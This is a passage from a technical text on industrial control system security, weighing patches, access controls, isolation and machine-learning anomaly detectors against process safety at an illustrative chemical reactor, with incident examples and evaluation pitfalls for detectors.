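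Stopping to patch and test has the lowest risk in the second column, but the plant loses production and needs an extra restart, which has hazards that the table leaves out. For many plants, though not for a waterworks, security therefore conflicts more with continuous production than with safety.

### Compensating countermeasures

A compensating countermeasure, such as a locked door that makes up for a weak login, can also protect a controller until its patch is ready. CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2026) advises owners to disable the device's web server through its security settings until they have installed an update. An attacker then has no web page through which to exploit the PHP flaws. The change is quick and reversible. WAGO also offered small patches for older firmware versions, so owners did not have to replace the whole firmware.

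The US agencies recommend similar measures for the Siemens controllers, including blocking their protocol at the outer firewall and letting only approved engineering computers connect. At the reactor, the simplest measures would be to keep the controller's key out of program mode and to unplug the engineering workstation when nobody is using it.

Such measures have limits that a patch does not.

Each measure blocks only particular routes of attack. Disabling a controller's web server protects against attacks through the web interface but not against attacks that use other flaws. The web flaw also remains, so the controller is exposed again if someone turns the server back on, such as a contractor who needs the settings page and does not know why it was off. Plants therefore need to record the reason for each measure and check that it is still in place, as they do with a safety trip.

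A countermeasure can also harm the plant. If operators use the web page to read a tank level, disabling it causes a loss of view. A new firewall rule can cut off a signal as easily as a bad patch can. These measures also need an impact analysis, but it is usually shorter because the controller's program stays the same.

Countermeasures and patches do not remove an attacker who is already inside. Code that Limes Security planted on its laboratory controllers survived a restart and stayed until someone rewrote the firmware. Most plants have no way to check what a controller is running. Before relying on a firewall around an old controller, or on a patch installed over its existing software, engineers should compare the controller's firmware and program with trusted copies.

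Finally, temporary measures tend to become permanent. If the firewall seems to work, the case for a costly patch looks weaker at every annual shutdown, and unpatched flaws accumulate behind the firewall. The 19-in-20 figure in the table then applies to all of them at once, since an intruder who gets past the firewall can use any of them.

### Update duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of digital products, including industrial controllers, to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and to provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must issue security updates separately from new features. This should help safety engineers, because a patch that only closes a flaw is easier to analyse than one that also changes other functions.

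The Act also favours automatic updates, switched on by default with a way to opt out. This would be alarming for a safety controller, because an update could change the trip overnight without a test. However, the Act's preamble excludes products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, particularly in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the update duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so most controllers now in plants will stay exempt for years. A controller can also easily outlast a five-year support period.

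The Act gives plants the right to expect a patch but does not oblige them to install it, and it leaves revalidation to them. An update that reduces security risk without changing a product's purpose is not a substantial modification under the Act, but under IEC 61511 the same update to a trip is a modification that needs analysis and authorisation. A manufacturer can therefore ship the patch without a new conformity assessment while the plant still has weeks of work to do.

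### Retraining a model

Machine-learning models also go out of date. If the reactor has the small anomaly detection model described earlier and the plant fits a larger cooling pump, the reactor cools faster and the model raises alerts about behaviour that is now normal. The model may also miss a partly blocked cooling pipe, because the larger pump compensates and the temperature looks as it did with the old pump. The plant then has to retrain the model on new data. Retraining can also be a security fix if someone has found a way to manipulate the model.

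The same three premises apply to replacing a model: leaving the old one in place is risky, the new one may have new faults, and the best time to test it against real equipment is during a shutdown. But deciding what to retest is much harder. A patch changes particular lines of code, and engineers can often trace which functions use them. Retraining can change every parameter in the model, so engineers cannot safely leave any part of it out of the retest.

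A retrained model can have a better average score but do worse on the faults that leave the operator least time to respond. Suppose the old model misses 10 of 200 simulated cooling faults and the retrained one misses 6, but 4 of those 6 are sudden pump failures, the most urgent faults, which the old model always caught. Engineers need to compare the two versions case by case and decide before the test which cases the new one must not get wrong.

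The number of tests required is another obstacle. If a model catches all *n* independent, representative test faults, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of such faults. To support a miss rate of 0.005, the trip's PFD, they would need about 600 faults with no misses. The reactor overheats once in 10 years, so collecting 600 real events would take 6,000 years. The faults therefore have to be simulated, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of the new pump. Staff also need new test faults for each retraining, because repeatedly choosing the version that does best on the same 600 would gradually fit the models to the test.

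Plants can run the new model alongside the old one for some weeks, recording its output without acting on it. This trial shows how many false alerts the new model raises in normal operation, but almost nothing about how it handles rare emergencies, which are unlikely to happen in those weeks. Rollback is also of limited use, because the old model is easy to restore but does not fit the new pump.

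Some models change without the plant deciding to change them. A model that keeps learning during operation has no fixed version to validate, and a supplier can replace a cloud-hosted model overnight, much as CrowdStrike replaced its detection files. The plant should insist on fixed versions of any model that can affect the process, and on a say in when those versions change.

The EU's AI Act offers a partial solution for high-risk systems, a category that includes certain safety components. If a provider specifies in advance how a system may change after sale, and the initial assessment covers those changes, they do not count as substantial modifications. This works for limits an engineer can state and check, such as a rule that the model must always raise an alert when the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is above 130 °C. It works much less well for a general promise that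 the model will perform as well as it did before.

If the model only advises the operator and the trip at 150 °C remains a separate, fixed rule, the plant can retrain the model every month without revalidating the trip. If the model controls the trip, every retraining modifies the SIS and requires the same analysis, authorisation and testing as a patch.

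## Lockouts, authentication and isolation

Plant staff can delay a patch until a shutdown, but security controls that deny access take effect while the plant is running. At the reactor, these controls matter most between 135 °C, when the alarm sounds, and 150 °C, when the trip should act. In that range an operator can add cooling water or stop the feed, but usually needs a working screen to do so. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, the operator has 15 minutes to act.

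### Account lockout

An account lockout blocks further logins after several wrong passwords, which makes passwords harder to guess. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and a program that tries one a second can try them all in under three hours. If the system allows only five attempts every 15 minutes, the same search takes about three weeks.

Requirement SR 1.11 of IEC 62443-3-3 requires the control system to limit consecutive failed login attempts, then deny access for a set period or until an administrator unlocks the account. An operator who has just come on shift, hears the alarm and mistypes the password several times could lose all 15 minutes to the lockout.

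The trip would still protect the reactor, so the lockout removes one protection layer. Suppose the alarm sounds once a year and operators bring the temperature back down nine times in ten, which leaves the trip with its usual one demand in 10 years. If lockouts shut the operators out at one alarm in 20, the trip faces

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 demands a year.

With a PFD of 0.005, that means one runaway in about 1,400 years instead of one in 2,000, which is still within the owner's limit of one in 1,000. But an attacker who knows none of the passwords can cause lockouts by entering wrong ones for every operator's account. If this locked the operators out at every alarm, the trip would face one demand a year and the reactor would run away once in 200 years.

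SR 1.11 makes an exception to lockout for workstations where operators must respond at once in an emergency. The European draft amendment to part 4-2, from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, also advises against automatic lockout in such cases. But the draft still requires lockout in every component that checks logins, with a "reasonable or configurable" limit. A maker could meet that wording with a fixed limit, so a buyer should check that the plant can switch lockout off on the operator's panel.

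In an appendix to the guide by Stouffer and colleagues, NIST (2023) adapts the US government's general security controls to OT. Operators in many plants stay logged in at all times, so NIST suggests a "log-over" function that lets one operator take over from another without closing the session. Instead of locking accounts, a plant can record failed logins and alert its security staff when there are too many. NIST keeps lockout for administrator accounts and engineering workstations, which the plant does not need for continuous operation. Lockout there would interfere little with running the reactor, but it would not have stopped the intruders at Petro Rabigh, who had stolen working passwords.

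### Session locks

A session lock blocks a control panel after a period of inactivity until someone logs in again, so that a visitor cannot use it unattended. Operators of a steady process may touch nothing for an hour, so the panel is likely to be locked when an alarm follows a quiet period.

A lock that only blocks commands does less harm than one that also blanks the screen, because the operator can still watch the temperature while typing the password. NIST's list includes a control that conceals the display, but it allows a physical barrier that keeps outsiders away from the screen instead. The reactor temperature should stay visible, since it is vital to the operator and of little use to a passer-by.

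SR 2.5, the session lock requirement in part 3-3, exempts operator workstations that staff need for an immediate emergency response. Plants that cannot use the lock should compensate with measures such as tighter physical security and more auditing. NIST gives similar guidance and also lets plants relax the lock where the screen is in a room with controlled access.

The draft amendment to part 4-2 has no such exemption in its session lock clause. Even at the lowest security level, every screen or panel that people use must lock after a configurable time. The general rule on essential functions still applies, so a maker has grounds for letting the plant turn the lock off, but an evaluator who reads only the session lock clause might fail the panel. The standards seller iTeh lists August 2027 as the amendment's publication date, which leaves time to add the exemption.

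### Zero trust and second factors

Zero trust security assumes that an attacker is already inside the network and checks every access request. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other US agencies and departments, advises plants on how to use this approach but calls it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office version wholesale. It recommends that every change to an access policy go through the same review as a change to equipment, including a safety review.

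Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a card or a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Part 3-3 requires it for people connecting through untrusted networks at security level 3, and on all networks at level 4. Part 4-2 is stricter, requiring it for components on every interface from level 3.

Operators may be unable to log in if their second authentication factor is unavailable, for example because a phone has no signal inside a steel building or a card is in a locker. Login can also fail if the server that checks it sits on the business network. If security staff cut that network off to contain an attack, nobody in the control room can log in. CISA and its partners advise against connecting the office and plant login systems directly, and want each part of the plant network to keep working without outside help.

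They would use multi-factor authentication mainly for privileged access from outside and for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems, where a delay does little harm. Older equipment that cannot check a second factor can sit behind a jump host, a hardened computer that all remote connections pass through. Physical access can also serve as the second factor. An operator who has passed a badge reader to enter the control room has already shown something besides a password, and loses no time during an alarm. This protection depends on the door being secure, and a contractor's badge also counts as a second factor.

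The agencies also recommend just-in-time access, which grants extra rights only when someone needs them and for a limited time. They warn that approval has to be prompt, because staff who wait too long find ways around the controls. They give no figures on how often access controls have delayed an operator, so their advice is based on experience and judgement.

### Expiring certificates and passwords

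A certificate is a digital file that a device uses to prove its identity until a set expiry date. A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen certificate, but CENELEC warns in its draft that short lifetimes can cause "significant operational issues" in control systems. For example, if a technician installs the reactor's three thermometers on the same day with one-year certificates, all three certificates expire at the same moment. Two-out-of-three voting protects against one faulty thermometer, but here the trip's logic would reject all three readings. The reactor would then either shut down unnecessarily or lose its protection, depending on the design. Staggering the expiry dates by a few months prevents this shared failure.

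CISA and its partners prefer digital signatures to full encryption, partly because an expired certificate "will not halt operations" if the messages remain readable. Operations continue only if the receiving device keeps accepting readings whose signatures it can no longer fully trust. If it accepts every reading regardless of signature, an attacker can send false ones, which the signatures were meant to prevent. It is safer to raise an alarm well before the certificate expires and, for a short time afterward, accept only readings signed with the key the device already knows.

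The published part 4-2 limits the lifetime of people's passwords from security level 3 upward. The draft amendment drops that limit and keeps one only for software and device passwords, at level 4. Under the draft, operators would be less likely to find that their passwords have expired, but two controllers could still lose contact if nobody renewed theirs.

### Emergency access and the weaknesses it reopens

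The standards and guides offer several ways to keep operators in control when a normal login fails, but each allows some of the access the login was meant to prevent.

| Remedy | Where it appears | How it helps | Weakness it reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local emergency controls without a login | IEC 62443 | The operator can stop the reactor at once | Anyone who reaches the button can stop it too |
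| One account for the operator role, in a staffed room | IEC 62443, CISA | A shift stays logged in and hands over without delay | Records show the role, not the person, and people who leave still know the password |
| Alarm in place of lockout | NIST | Wrong passwords never shut an operator out | Guessing continues until someone responds |
| Emergency or "break-glass" account | CISA, NIST | Staff have another way in when normal logins fail | One stolen credential gets past the other checks |
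| Supervisor override | IEC 62443 | An operator gets extra rights for a set time without logging in again | A careless or impersonated supervisor can switch off a restriction |

Shared role accounts also conflict with part 3-3 of the standard, which requires the system to identify each person individually from security level 2 upward. A control room with such a target level therefore needs a compensating countermeasure, such as a badge reader and a written shift log. CISA and its partners accept shared accounts in some plants, provided that there are physical controls and procedures for when an employee leaves the company. Shared accounts also depend on the control room staying staffed. If the night-shift operator goes out to inspect a pump, a session with full control of the reactor stays open.

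Raising an alarm instead of locking the account works better with long passwords. An attacker could guess a four-digit code before anyone on the security team responds, but guessing a random password of 12 letters and digits online would take far longer than the life of the plant. Long passwords are harder to type in a hurry, but operators who stay logged in seldom have to.

Emergency access is "non-negotiable" for CISA and its partners, who recommend break-glass accounts with limited lifespans and strict auditing. However, an expired account is no help in an emergency. Staff can test the emergency login as they test the trip. If it stops working unnoticed once every five years on average, and staff test it once a year, the formula λT/2 gives a 10% chance that it fails when they need it. Monthly tests reduce that to under 1% but expose the password to more people, so staff should change it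 after each test and confirm that the new one works.

At level 4, CENELEC's draft requires support for dual approval, in which two people must agree to an action that could seriously affect an essential function. It gives the example of changing the set point of a critical process, and notes that emergency shutdown typically needs no second person. At the reactor, however, the operator may be able to avoid a shutdown by lowering the set point from 120 °C. One solution is to let one person lower it within a fixed range but require two people to raise it. The range needs a lower limit because a mixture that is too cold may stop reacting, and the unreacted chemicals that build up could then all react at once when it warms.

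### Quarantining a controller

Suppose security staff discover that someone has altered the program in the reactor's cooling-water controller. Disconnecting the controller from the network would cut off the attacker, but the operator could no longer see its readings or change its set point. If the altered program kept running, it could continue to send too little cooling water, and nobody could correct it. The trip would then be the only remaining protection, and the same attacker may have reached it through the data link.

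Shutting the reactor down at the same time may not solve this. The chemicals left in the vessel go on reacting and giving off heat after the feed stops, so the reactor still needs cooling water for some time. The better order is to send someone to work the valve by hand, stop the feed, wait for the vessel to cool and then disconnect the controller. If the attacker is closing the valve, staff may have to disconnect the controller sooner, but they still need someone at the valve first.

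CISA and its partners warn that aggressive isolation can cause safety incidents. They want security staff and operators to work out together which functions can continue under isolation, and for how long. Staff have to weigh the risk of disruption against the risk of leaving the attacker in place. Sometimes a plant can begin with "soft segmentation", which sets a defined boundary inside the network without disconnecting everything at once. At the reactor, that could mean blocking program changes to the cooling controller while still letting readings and set points through. This would leave the altered program running, and an attacker who controls the operator's screen could still send false set points.

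The agencies give two examples of this decision. If a plant detects a compromise on its safety network, shutting down early can limit the damage to lost money. If the compromise is on an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the owner may choose to keep the plant running. Shutting down early suits a reactor with working cooling, but not a waterworks or a power station that supplies a hospital.

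### Cutting remote access

The reactor's remote connection lets the trip's manufacturer diagnose faults, and staff can disconnect it with little immediate effect on the process. In its recommended controls for OT, NIST adds the ability to disconnect remote access at every impact level. It says that disconnecting should not affect operations and that OT staff should be trained to do it.

That condition is hard to meet where nobody is on site. A water company may run dozens of unstaffed pumping stations from one control room, and CISA and its partners accept that such spread-out systems may need remote access to operate. Cutting all remote access would remove the company's control as well as the attacker's. With separate connections for operators and maintenance contractors, the company could cut one and keep the other, as long as the attacker did not enter through the operators' connection.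 Each station would also need local logic that can keep the water level safe while nobody is connected, and a crew that can reach it before the tank runs dry.

Supermarket refrigeration is a milder example of equipment that staff can reach but attackers can also control remotely. In October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function of refrigerators in French supermarkets, spoiling fresh food (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). The broadcaster BFMTV counted about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 run by Coopérative U, while CNA's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) gives a total of more than 400.

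According to BFMTV, the attackers targeted older versions of software for controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Poireault (2026) found in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that at least two stores with Dixell controllers also had their food stocks disrupted, so replacing one maker's software may not be enough. The head of Coopérative U said that its staff were working with specialists to restore refrigeration. If the affected stores had a local fallback, it did not save all of the food.

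### When companies disconnected themselves

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. It shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from spreading to the control system. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told a US Senate committee that staff had stopped all 5,500 miles within about 15 minutes. By the time the restart began five days later, panic buying had emptied many filling stations. A stopped pipeline is physically safe, so the shutdown protected people nearby, but it left others without fuel.

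Ransomware spread through the computers of the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019. The company could not simply shut down its smelters, because molten metal begins to solidify within hours and can ruin the equipment. It isolated its plants from one another and switched to manual operation where it could. The smelters kept running with extra manual work, but the extruded aluminium business lost much of its output for days.

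Both attacks hit business computers, so neither company had to disconnect a controller that an attacker had altered while it was running a dangerous process. The cases are better evidence about the cost of isolation than about its safety. They do suggest that a plant's options in an attack depend on earlier preparation. Hydro could isolate its smelters because staff were able to run them by hand, a skill people lose if a plant never uses it.

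CISA and its partners therefore want response plans to state when and where staff should disconnect systems and who is authorised to do it. They recommend reviewing the plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. Staff at the reactor could test their plan by disconnecting the cooling controller from the network during a planned shutdown, with the vessel full of water instead of chemicals, and timing how long the operator takes to reach the valve. If that takes 12 minutes and the temperature can rise from 135 °C to 150 °C in 15 minutes, the operator has three minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do.

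## Anomaly detection and automatic response

An operator with only three minutes to respond needs early warning of trouble. An anomaly detector, such as the small model that monitors how the reactor responds to its cooling valve, may provide it. Plants can also let the detector trigger a response without waiting for a person, which saves time but means that every false alarm affects the physical process.

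### How a detector learns what is normal

Some detectors monitor network traffic. At the reactor, most of this traffic is the temperature controller's repeated requests for thermometer readings, and an engineering workstation connects a few times a year. A detector that has learned this pattern can flag an unfamiliar laptop or a program change at three in the morning. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, note that plant networks suit this approach because their communication is repetitive and predictable.

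Other detectors read process values, so they can detect the effects of an attack whatever route the attacker took. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) describes several that were tested on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers use as a test site. In one, a model predicts each sensor's next reading from its past readings. The detector adds up the differences between prediction and measurement and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so it can catch a slow drift as well as a sudden jump. At the reactor, a thermometer that reads 2 °C below the prediction would not raise an alarm after one minute, but would after half an hour.

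Detectors also differ in their training data. Raman and colleagues trained one on recordings of both normal operation and attacks. It caught more than 99.93% of attacks of the kinds it had seen, with no false alarms, but missed new kinds. Attacking a plant to collect examples is rarely practical, so many detectors learn from normal operation alone and flag anything unusual enough. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, such as a switch to the spare pump.

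### What a false alarm costs

A plant can use an alarm to alert a person, block network traffic, or act on the process itself, for example by tripping the reactor. The right choice depends heavily on how many alarms are false.

Suppose a detector checks the reactor once a minute, wrongly flags 0.1% of normal checks, and catches 95% of attacks, which occur once a year.

- False alarms: 525,600 checks × 0.001 ≈ 526 a year.
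- Real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a year.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 / 526.95 ≈ 0.0018, or about one in 550.

The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of normal checks, but almost all its alarms are false because attacks are so rare. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 550,000 normal checks. In their AI guidance, CISA and its partners therefore ask plant owners to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives.

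Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every two years if they were independent of each other. False alarms are rarely independent, because a new pump or a hot day looks just as unusual a minute later.

The table shows how much time the 526 false alarms would take up under each use, assuming 15 minutes to check an alarm, 30 minutes for a block, and two days for a shutdown and restart.

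| Use | Result of the false alarms |
|---|---|
| Alert a person | About 130 hours of checking a year |
| Block a network link | The link is closed for about 263 hours a year, or 3% of the time |
| Trip the reactor | A trip after every 17 hours of running on average, so about 135 trips a year and a reactor that runs a quarter of the time |

The harm done by blocking a link depends on what the link carries. Blocking program changes to the trip's controller inconveniences engineers only if they are changing the program at the time, whereas blocking the temperature readings leaves the operator unable to monitor the temperature. Lamberts and colleagues warn that simply blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack.

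### Scores from the SWaT water plant

SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators and purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. Its public recordings cover seven days of normal operation, from which detectors learn, and four days in which researchers carried out 41 attacks. Kim, Choi and colleagues report in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that attacks take up 12.33% of the time in the test recordings.

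Raman and colleagues found that between 35% and 64% of the alarms from four detectors trained only on normal SWaT data were false, which they called unacceptable. The share would be far higher in a real plant, where attacks are rarer. If 56% of a detector's alarms are false when attacks fill 12% of the time, only about one in 1,600 of its alarms would be real in a plant under attack for one hour a year. Their model that predicts individual sensors caught about 99.91% of anomalies in the flow meters and water levels with no false alarms.

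The scores that researchers report can also be misleading. Many report accuracy, the share of moments a detector classifies correctly, but Lamberts and colleagues point out that a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.88 on SWaT. The F1 score is less prone to this problem because it combines precision, the share of alarm time that coincides with an attack, with recall, the share of attack time that the detector flags. However, one SWaT attack lasted 9.5 hours and makes up 63% of all the attack time, so a neural network that missed it had low recall even though it caught most of the others.

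A practice called point adjustment distorts the F1 score much more. If a detector flags any single moment of an attack, the evaluator counts the whole attack as detected, on the argument that one alarm is enough for an operator to act. Kim and colleagues showed that random scores can then match or beat published detectors. For example, a program that flags one second in 1,000 at random is practically certain to hit the 9.5-hour attack at least once, which earns it credit for all 34,200 seconds. In the rest of the recording it flags only about 400 normal seconds. With that one attack alone, its precision is about 99%, its recall is at least 62%, and its F1 score is about 0.76.

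Scores on SWaT fall without point adjustment. A benchmark of deep-learning models, *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, reports a best F1 score of 0.509 on SWaT, compared with almost 1.0 on some network traffic datasets. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained neural network scored about as well as published methods.

Lamberts and colleagues ran five detectors on SWaT, along with a program that raised alarms by coin toss. A plot of the alarms over time showed that the detector that scored best on many measures was the least usable, because it raised so many short false alarms. The coin-toss program scored better than two of the real detectors on one of the newer measures meant to replace point adjustment.

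*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested these replacement measures on six other benchmarks and reached a milder conclusion. With a single random run, none of them readily gave random scores a high rating. With the best of 41 random runs, the measure that had favoured the coin toss rated random scores nearly as high as the best real detector on 98% of the recordings. A researcher who tries many versions and reports the best one can therefore get a good score without a good detector.

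Some rules for counting detections would also be too lenient for the reactor. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) counts an alarm raised up to 15 minutes after an attack ends as a detection, because the physical effects last. The reactor's operator has at most 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip.

### Tests from 2026

Recent studies have tested whether detectors' good scores hold outside the recordings that produced them. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) used data from a test site with real controllers and a simulated chemical reactor, with normal operation and attacks recorded separately. Detectors that read computer and network activity could tell the two recordings apart before the first attack began, so part of their apparent skill came from recognising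 the recording.

They then compared each attack with quiet periods in the same recording. They measured AUC, the chance that a moment under attack gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of a detector combining the computer and network data fell by as much as 0.54, and the physical readings became the most useful single source. Some of that fall may come from attacks whose effects lingered into the quiet periods.

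Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Detection Fail?* that a false-alarm rate set on old data can be badly wrong on new data. They set the threshold so that 1% of the normal SWaT training data would exceed it. In the later recording, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal time, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. The 0.1% in the reactor example would be too low for a detector whose plant has changed since training.

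Updating a detector's model of normal behavior helps only sometimes. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, Shi and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with constant updates, and 0.809 with updates only where the readings had clearly drifted. One detector's AUC on SWaT fell by 0.369 after an update. An update during a long attack can also make the detector treat the attack as normal and stop flagging it.

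*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) is the most useful test for a plant owner because it sets the false-alarm rate before comparing detectors. With a check every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, compared 11 detectors on records from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to both sets of records, scaled to each plant's usual range. The table shows the share of disturbed moments that the best detector in each family flagged at the second of four severity levels. "Classical" means the kind of statistical methods that process plants have used for decades.

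| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Small, plausible set-point changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

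The classical methods mostly maintained their performance on the real loop, but the neural methods' scores fell sharply. A detector that scores 0.10 may still have noticed the disturbance, because the score counts moments rather than events. Blakely did not tune the neural networks to each plant, and all the detectors had already trained on the period used for testing. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (2024), which simulated an industrial autoclave, also found that simple methods did very well. The main difficulty there was fluctuating background conditions.

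A good detector can still miss a particular fault. One of Blakely's detectors measures only how fast readings change, so it missed a constant offset completely. It also rated a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a stuck sensor's readings vary unusually little. A plant therefore needs detectors that measure different things, and each one adds false alarms.

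### Alarm overload

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. One valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel that they could not leave. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, and 26 people were hurt. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and a half seconds. The control system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priorities gave the operators little help in deciding what to do first.

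None of those alarms came from a security detector, and one detector would hardly have made a difference. ISA's standard on alarm management treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator, and the illustrative detector adds 1.4. But 100 such detectors, one for each major pump, vessel and network segment, would add 144, almost the whole allowance. During an upset, many detectors would also raise alarms at once, because the plant would not be operating normally.

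CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI in plants. These errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes, and may cause unnecessary downtime or a safety incident. Their hypothetical generator project requires false alarms to be rare and every alarm to come with context. Many detectors cannot supply that context. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that machine-learning detectors do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker manipulated, so operators struggle to find the cause. A reactor operator knows how to respond to an alarm that reads "High temperature, 135 °C" but not to one that reads "anomaly score 0.97".

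Sending the alerts to security staff keeps them off the operator's screen, but the security staff then have to deal with the false alarms. If staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms investigate only one alert in ten, they will notice fewer than 10% of attacks, even with a detector that catches 95%.

### Spurious trips

Shutdown and restart have their own hazards, even though a trip is supposed to be the safe choice. Operators take the process through temperatures and levels it rarely reaches, often by hand and with some alarms bypassed. The US Chemical Safety Board, citing the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, reports that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. The resulting explosion killed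 15 people and injured 180.

If one reactor restart in 100,000 ended in a runaway, the 135 restarts a year in the illustration would cause 0.00135 runaways a year, which is more than the 0.001 the owner tolerates from all causes combined.

According to a note to the hazard analysis clause of IEC 61508, reproduced in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, analysts should consider whether a safety function might create a new hazard when it acts, either on a real demand or spuriously. If so, the plant may need another safety function to deal with that hazard. When a reactor's trip opens a vent, for example, the plant needs somewhere safe for the vented gas to go.

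The note covers safety functions. A security product that can close a valve or stop a pump may have the same physical effect as a safety function, but plant operators may not think to apply the note to it because it isn't one. Operators who let such a product act should apply the note's analysis to its actions.

### Emergencies that look like attacks

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979, in which about half the core melted, the plant's computer printed question marks for any core temperature above 700 °F (371 °C), the top of its programmed range. Technicians who measured some of the sensors by hand got readings above 2,000 °F, but their superiors dismissed these as faulty.

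A security filter can mistake a real emergency for false data. Suppose a filter protects a reactor's automatic shutdown from false data by rejecting any temperature reading that rises faster than 2 °C a minute, because no normal record contains such a rise. In a fast runaway, the temperature might climb 10 °C a minute. The filter would reject the true readings and keep passing on the last accepted value, say 140 °C, so the shutdown would never trigger. Two-out-of-three voting would not help, since the filter would reject the readings from all three thermometers.

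If one overheating in ten is that fast, the trip's PFD rises from 0.005 to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 0.105,

and the reactor runs away about once in 95 years instead of once in 2,000.

Machine learning makes detectors more likely to mistake an emergency for an attack because the records they learn from contain few emergencies. In Blakely's records from the sodium loop, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady operation, and none showed a startup, a shutdown or trouble. A detector trained on them cannot distinguish an emergency from an attack, because both differ from the training records.

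The same overlap undermines the estimate that a block would close a link 3% of the time. If blocks happened at random, they would rarely coincide with the reactor's yearly alarm, but if overheating sets off the detector, the block comes when the operator needs the link. The trip then faces one demand a year, as it did when an attacker locked every operator out, and the reactor runs away once in 200 years.

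One remedy is to run the detector in parallel with the trip. The trip acts on the raw readings, and the detector only reports the ones that look odd. This leaves the trip exposed to an attacker who feeds it false normal readings, but filtering the readings first may not stop that either, since every detector in Blakely's comparison failed to flag replayed data. Alternatively, the trip's logic can count a rejected reading as a vote to shut down. This protects against a fast runaway but causes more spurious trips, and it gives an attacker an easy way to stop the plant.

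### Scans that disturb equipment

Security tools can also cause harm without raising an alarm. A passive detector only monitors copies of network traffic, so it can hardly disturb the equipment, but it cannot detect devices that never communicate. Active scanning sends messages to every address and records which devices reply. It produces a fuller list of equipment, which plants need for patching, but old controllers may not tolerate unexpected messages.

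In 2005, Sandia National Laboratories in the US described three cases in which network scans or tests disrupted industrial systems. During a simple scan, a robotic arm nearly three metres long, which had been on standby, swung through 180 degrees. Another scan froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. At a gas utility, consultants hired to test the office network strayed into the control network and locked it up, leaving the company unable to send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

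Newer controllers are usually sturdier, but Lamberts and colleagues note that industrial equipment can stay in use for up to 30 years, so some older ones are still running. Plants can scan a spare controller first, or scan during a shutdown. Scanning the reactor's trip controller while the reactor is running would be hard to justify, because if the scan froze the controller, it might trip the plant needlessly or fail to trip it when needed.

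### The case for automatic response

The main argument for letting software respond to intrusions is speed. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour, opening breakers remotely while operators watched. CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 51 seconds, which is too short for anyone on a night shift to diagnose an intrusion. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, and its figures come largely from office networks. AI tools that write attack scripts are likely to shorten these times further.

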